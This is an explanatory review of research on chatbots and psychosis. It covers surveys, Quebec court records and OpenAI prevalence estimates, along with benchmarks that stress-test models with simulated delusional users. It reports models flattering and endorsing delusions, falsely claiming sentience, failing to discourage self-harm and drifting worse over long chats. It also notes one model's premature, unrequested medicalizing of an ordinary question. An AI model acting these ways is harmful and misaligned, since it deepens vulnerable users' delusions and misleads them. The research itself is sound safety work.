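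The patients in these records were already in psychiatric care, so the study is mainly evidence about worsening. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, studied people who mostly were not in psychiatric care. In July 2025, the month of Wei's essay, they surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through an online platform and analyzed responses from 952. On a standard questionnaire about early psychotic symptoms and the distress they cause, 28% screened at "elevated risk". Only a clinician's assessment could confirm that any of them was at high risk, and the survey did not include one.

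The two groups were about equally likely to have tried generative AI. Among the 846 who had, those at elevated risk used it more often and more personally:

| Among users of generative AI | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| See it as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| See it as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Have found hidden truths about the world through it | 17.8% | 3.6% |
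| Get facts from it about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

The last two rows are partly circular, though they look alarming and come close to Wei's themes. One questionnaire covers strange beliefs and the other covers strange beliefs involving AI, so people who agree with the first will tend to agree with the second. Some items also pick up opinions that are not delusional. Nearly 15% of the low-risk group agreed that AI is basically a bid for world control by the powerful, which is a fairly ordinary political view.

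Buck and Maheux surveyed participants only once, so they can't tell whether AI use contributes to the symptoms, the symptoms lead to AI use, or something like loneliness contributes to both. The survey suggests that many young people with possible early symptoms are discussing them with chatbots. Any harmful replies could therefore reach many of the people most vulnerable to them.

Court records describe much sicker people. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* covers 29 Quebec decisions, up to the end of 2025, about people with psychotic disorders whose delusions involved AI or related technology. AI was central to the delusion in 15 of them, for example as a force directing the person's actions, and a side element in the other 14. Courts recorded violence towards others in 12 of the 15 cases where AI was central and 8 of the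 14 where it was a side element. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 2.91, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 13.45).

The decisions differed more clearly in how they explained the violence. They linked it directly to AI in nine of the 15 cases where AI was central and in two of the others. But this is close to true by definition, because the coding rules counted AI as central if it served to justify the person's behaviour. The authors conclude that AI themes do not appear to be an independent risk factor for violence, and that courts should look at treatable factors such as poor insight and missed medication. The advice is sensible, but 29 cases are too few to rule out a substantial effect of AI themes on violence. The decisions also concern delusions about AI, which need not involve any chatbot use.

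### What 0.07% means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) gives an initial estimate of how common possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency are. About 0.07% of weekly users show them, and they appear in 0.01% of messages.

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. 0.07% of 800 million users is 560,000 people a week, the figure Shah and Morrin also give. With 900 million users, the figure would be 630,000, but that assumes the rate stayed the same as the user base grew and OpenAI changed its models.

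*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that more than a million users, about 0.15%, show signs of severe distress, "including suicidal ideation and delusion". That matches 0.15% of 800 million users, or 1.2 million, but OpenAI's 0.15% refers to users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI gives a separate, lower figure for psychosis and mania. The two figures can't be added together because some users fall into both groups.

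OpenAI's system flagged these people because of what they typed, not because they had a diagnosis. A novelist, a worried relative or someone joking could type something that resembles a delusion. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 each week, it would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, which is most of the 560,000 flagged. The system will also miss people who are psychotic but don't show it in what they type.

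The estimate is even weaker evidence about cause, because it lacks a comparison group, as the press cases did. OpenAI does not give the rate among similar people who do not use ChatGPT, or show whether the rate rises as people use it more. (The Danish records study happens to produce the same percentage, as 38 out of 54,000 is also 0.07%. This is a coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes describe some harm from a chatbot, of any kind.)

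### What clinicians say in autumn 2026

In answer to the magazine's question, Sarma says a chatbot would "probably not" trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, but adds that "we don't know for sure." He takes seriously the possibility that chatbots make an episode worse or bring it on earlier.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, is more cautious still and holds that the evidence cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse. That is a fair reading of the research, because nobody has run the comparison that would prove it. But it seems too strict a standard for a doctor whose patient has stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice. Østergaard thinks clinicians already know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and they can act on that warning without waiting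 for proof of cause.

In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 97% of psychologists said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, but only 15% reported patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* puts the sample at more than 1,200, so 15% would be around 180 psychologists. That figure doesn't measure how many patients were affected, and "distorted thinking" includes much that is not psychosis.

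Headlines have made stronger claims than the research. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, published on October 2, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on a paper from Northeastern University London and King's College London about emotional relationships with chatbots. The paper draws on existing research. The headline says chatbots appear to cause serious psychological harms, but the article itself says only that heavy use "can be linked" to bad outcomes, including worse symptoms.

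Five days later, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* described the evidence as mainly case reports, opinion pieces and simulated experiments. It counted one earlier published analysis, from Denmark, of how often the problem occurs. The paper reviews patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee to estimate prevalence and describe the chatbot's role in each episode.

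Sarma's group at UCSF is inviting psychiatric patients to share their chatbot logs, which it compares with what their clinicians know about their health. If the logs go back far enough, they could show whether the long nights of chatting began before or after the first symptoms. They will be less informative about people who were never ill, since everyone in the study is already a patient.

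## Do chatbots amplify delusions in controlled tests?

A case report can't show what the patient would have believed if the chatbot had answered differently. An experiment could, but as Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, provoking long delusional episodes in real people would be unethical. Most researchers therefore use a fixed script or a simulated user, which is a language model prompted to play a person talking to the chatbot.

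Researchers running these tests are looking for what Augustin, Pollak and Morrin call an "amplification spiral": a user voices a belief, the chatbot affirms and elaborates on it, and the user comes back more convinced. A language model also takes the earlier conversation as input for each reply, so the more the conversation favours the belief, the more likely the next reply is to continue it. In one simulation by Shimgekar and colleagues, the user believed that a website's moderators were secretly talking about them. The chatbot replied that this "does sound alarming" and asked whether the user had noticed other signs of being watched.

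*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models the loop mathematically. In the model, even an idealised user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can spiral if the chatbot is sycophantic. Stopping the chatbot from making things up and warning the user about sycophancy both lower the risk but don't eliminate it. The model shows that such a loop is possible, but not how often it happens in real conversations.

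*The Psychogenic Machine*, an early benchmark that Au Yeung and colleagues released in September 2025, tested eight models on 16 conversations written by a clinician. Each conversation had 12 user messages, which progressed from loneliness or curiosity to acting on a delusion. Another model scored the replies from 0 (grounds the user in reality) to 2 (agrees with the delusion or builds on it). The average was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best at 0.26, GPT-5 scored 0.42, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst at 1.34. The models suggested getting help in only 37% of the replies scored for this, and they did worse when the user hinted at a delusion than when the user stated it openly.

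The user's messages in that benchmark did not depend on the chatbot's replies, so the benchmark could show how models respond to a growing delusion but not whether their responses make it grow.

### Simulated users from Reddit

In March 2026, Shimgekar and colleagues let the simulated user react. They picked 1,166 people from an archive of Reddit posts from April 2019, each of whom had posted at least 100 times in forums such as r/Paranoia and r/HearingVoicesNetwork. The controls had posted in forums on subjects like cooking and engineering, but not in the mental health forums. The team matched the two groups on how much they posted, 74 features of their language, and the general content of their posts, which left 18,596 controls.

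Each simulated user was played by GPT-5 nano, a small model that was given five of a person's posts and told to reply in that person's style. It then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with one of two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. A text classifier gave each turn a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the text was delusion-related. The team had trained the classifier on 1,500 posts from the delusion-related forums and 1,500 from the others. It was about 93% accurate on posts it had not seen, but that figure measures only how well it could tell which kind of forum a post came from. When two people read 100 of the posts, their judgement matched the forum label 80% of the time.

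With all three chatbots, scores rose by about 0.02 a turn in the delusion group and fell by about 0.013 a turn among the controls. Over 34 turns, a rise of 0.02 a turn adds up to about two-thirds of the scale. The average score was between 0.72 and 0.75 in the delusion group and just under 0.4 among the controls.

The paper's introduction describes this as an average increase of 233% over the controls, without showing the calculation. The percentage may compare the slopes, since the gap between them is roughly 215% to 270% of the control slope, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, but this is a guess. It can't compare the average scores, because the delusion group's average is only about double the controls'. It does not mean that anyone became 233% more deluded, and the slopes are easier to interpret.

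The team also sorted the conversations into 11 themes. Scepticism about reality, such as talk of simulations and fakery, rose fastest, and the chatbots often responded with remarks like "it can be difficult to fully prove what is real". The paper also highlights compulsive reasoning, where the chatbots tended to reason through the user's worry. Repeated reassurance can make that kind of worry worse.

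But talk of astrology rose about as fast as compulsive reasoning, and a theme with keywords such as "warming" and "antarctica" also rose. Neither astrology nor climate change is in itself a delusion, so the classifier may partly be measuring which subjects are popular in the delusion-related forums, as Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge.

They then tried to fix this by giving the chatbot the score of the user's latest message before each reply and telling it to respond accordingly. With this change, scores fell by 0.017 to 0.019 a turn. When the user worried about moderators, the chatbot said it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended, and offered to explain how moderation works or help find support.

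This is the most persuasive part of the study. The comparison with the controls is weaker, because simulated users built from different posts might drift apart whoever they talked to. In the test of the fix, the simulated users came from the same delusion-related posts and only the chatbot's instructions changed, yet the users' language went the other way. The chatbot's replies clearly matter to a simulated user. (A falling score could still mean only that the conversation moved on to a duller subject, such as how to appeal a ban.)

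No real person took part in the delusion-related conversations. GPT-5 nano has no illness and no life outside the chat, and two language models can push each other in directions a person would not go. Some of the forums are also a poor fit. For example, people who post in r/Depersonalization often feel unreal, but many know it is only a feeling. The score measures language, and Shimgekar and colleagues do not claim that it measures psychosis.

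### Real conversations, replayed

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, started from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. They cut out 589 stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had shown at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. At each user message, the model under test wrote its own reply, which GPT-5.1 then judged. The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour, for nine of the models:

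| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 19.8% | 24.2% | 17.7% |
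| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

The original chatbots had endorsed delusions in 85% of their replies, but Moore and colleagues chose the conversations for that reason, so almost any model would look better by comparison. Even GPT-4o endorsed delusions in only 37% of its replies in the replay. The replay also leaves out the memory and hidden instructions that the original chatbots may have had, so the rates could be higher in real use.

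Newer models generally do better, but not always. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions, and GPT-5.4 was far better than both. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on 2.5 Pro, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions more often than the 2.5 version (62% against 48%). Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the smaller and older Haiku 4.5. Even GPT-5.4 introduced metaphysical themes in 41% of the replies scored for them. The ranking calls for some caution because the judge was an OpenAI model and OpenAI's newest models did best.

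Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. In one conversation about AI sentience, Qwen3.5 wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o and referred users to outside help more appropriately, but it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The team also tested one model twice through the same API, two months apart, and its behaviour completely reversed. A score from any of these benchmarks may therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name has not changed.

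### Noticing the problem and acting on it

A chatbot can avoid endorsing a delusion and still miss signs that the user is becoming ill. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested for this by sending 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The fictional sender, a stressed and isolated remote worker, first asks about online privacy and gradually comes to suspect that algorithms are steering his friends, coworkers and family. Four psychology students rated how far each reply recognised a possible mental health problem.

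Claude Haiku 4.5 first raised one on day 3, Opus 4.5 on day 5 and Sonnet 4.5 on day 6. GPT-5.1 did so on day 7 or 14, depending on the version. Six others, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first did so between days 21 and 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Gemini 2.5 models never did.

Claude Sonnet 4 had performed best of the eight models in Au Yeung and colleagues' *The Psychogenic Machine*. The most likely explanation for the difference in results is that the two tests measure different behavior. A model can score well in *The Psychogenic Machine* by declining to confirm that anyone is spying on the user, but still answer questions about surveillance for a month without suggesting that something is wrong.

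A model can also react too early. On day 3, the user had slept badly and asked a fair question about whether companies can track people closely enough to influence them. Haiku 4.5 was already telling him to stop talking to it, which Sterna and colleagues call "premature medicalization". GPT-5.1 had the opposite fault. It eventually treated the conversation as a clinical matter but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Each model went through the script only once, so the exact days are only a rough guide.

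Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between noticing and acting in *Lost in Delusion*, which used a better design. They created 30 fictional people based on 40 reported cases and simulated each one twice, once in distress with a delusion and once in the same distress without it. The conversations ran for 16 turns and ended with talk of self-harm, suicide or harming others.

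When the delusion was present, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed it, at least in part, in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The delusion also changed how the weaker models handled danger. In the final phase, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, suggested getting help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. When researchers asked the models to rate the user's distress, the models recognised it nearly as often with the delusion as without it, but the weaker ones treated it as part of the story.

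Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, by contrast, suggested help more often when there was a delusion. But Haiku's caution also led it to dismiss users' feelings more than GPT-5.5 did.

### What a long conversation does

At least one of the better models still behaves worse in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to 350 earlier messages from the same real conversations. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages also raised its rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and its rate of romantic or otherwise attached behaviours by about 6, even after the team adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

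Not every model gets worse as a conversation goes on. In *Lost in Delusion*, Haiku 4.5 suggested help more and more often, and did so in nearly every reply by turn 8, although 16 turns is short compared with the real logs. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used longer conversations with a simulated user who believed the world was a computer simulation. They tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. PC Gamer quotes Nicholls telling Futurism that reinforcing delusions is "a preventable alignment failure, not an inherent property of the technology".

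Mehta and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of length. They analysed about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model to predict the next label from the earlier ones. *DelusionEval* and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draw on largely the same people as this study, so the three papers are not independent evidence.

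In the model, the user and the chatbot each influence the other's later messages and their own, which makes four channels. In each channel, a delusional message raises a running total *z*, which then decays at a rate λ per turn, so the influence halves every ln 2/λ turns. The log-odds that the next message is delusional equal a baseline plus β × *z* for each of the two channels that lead to its writer, where β is the channel's strength.

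Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, with a β of 5.68 and a half-life of under half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker (β = 1.25) but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages had a half-life of about 2.5 turns and was the largest cumulatively. On average, it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message, while each of the other effects raised them by a quarter to a half. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that the user sets spinning and that then keeps the delusion going.

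The model fitted the data significantly worse without the chatbot-to-user channel. This is only weak evidence of a two-way loop, because with so many messages even a tiny influence would be statistically significant. The method also shows only that some messages help predict later ones. An episode already under way could produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no influence.

### Instructions that help

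In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina and colleagues compared eight ways of prompting the four open models, and their results make the fix that Shimgekar and colleagues tried look less simple. Asking the model to assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to assist with harm, but this benefit largely disappeared when the user was deluded. Asking it to summarise the conversation first made it less likely to suggest help. Having the model assess whether the user was deluded and then write itself advice on how to respond was the only approach that clearly reduced its confirmation of delusions.

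That approach depends on the model recognising delusions, which the weakest models did badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages that showed distress but no delusion. Shimgekar and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate classifier, but it was trained on Reddit forums and might flag a person who likes astrology.

None of these fixes removes the chatbot's earlier replies from the conversation. If those replies do the most to sustain a delusion, as Mehta and colleagues estimate, starting a new conversation might help more than a better prompt, provided the chatbot's memory doesn't carry the story over.
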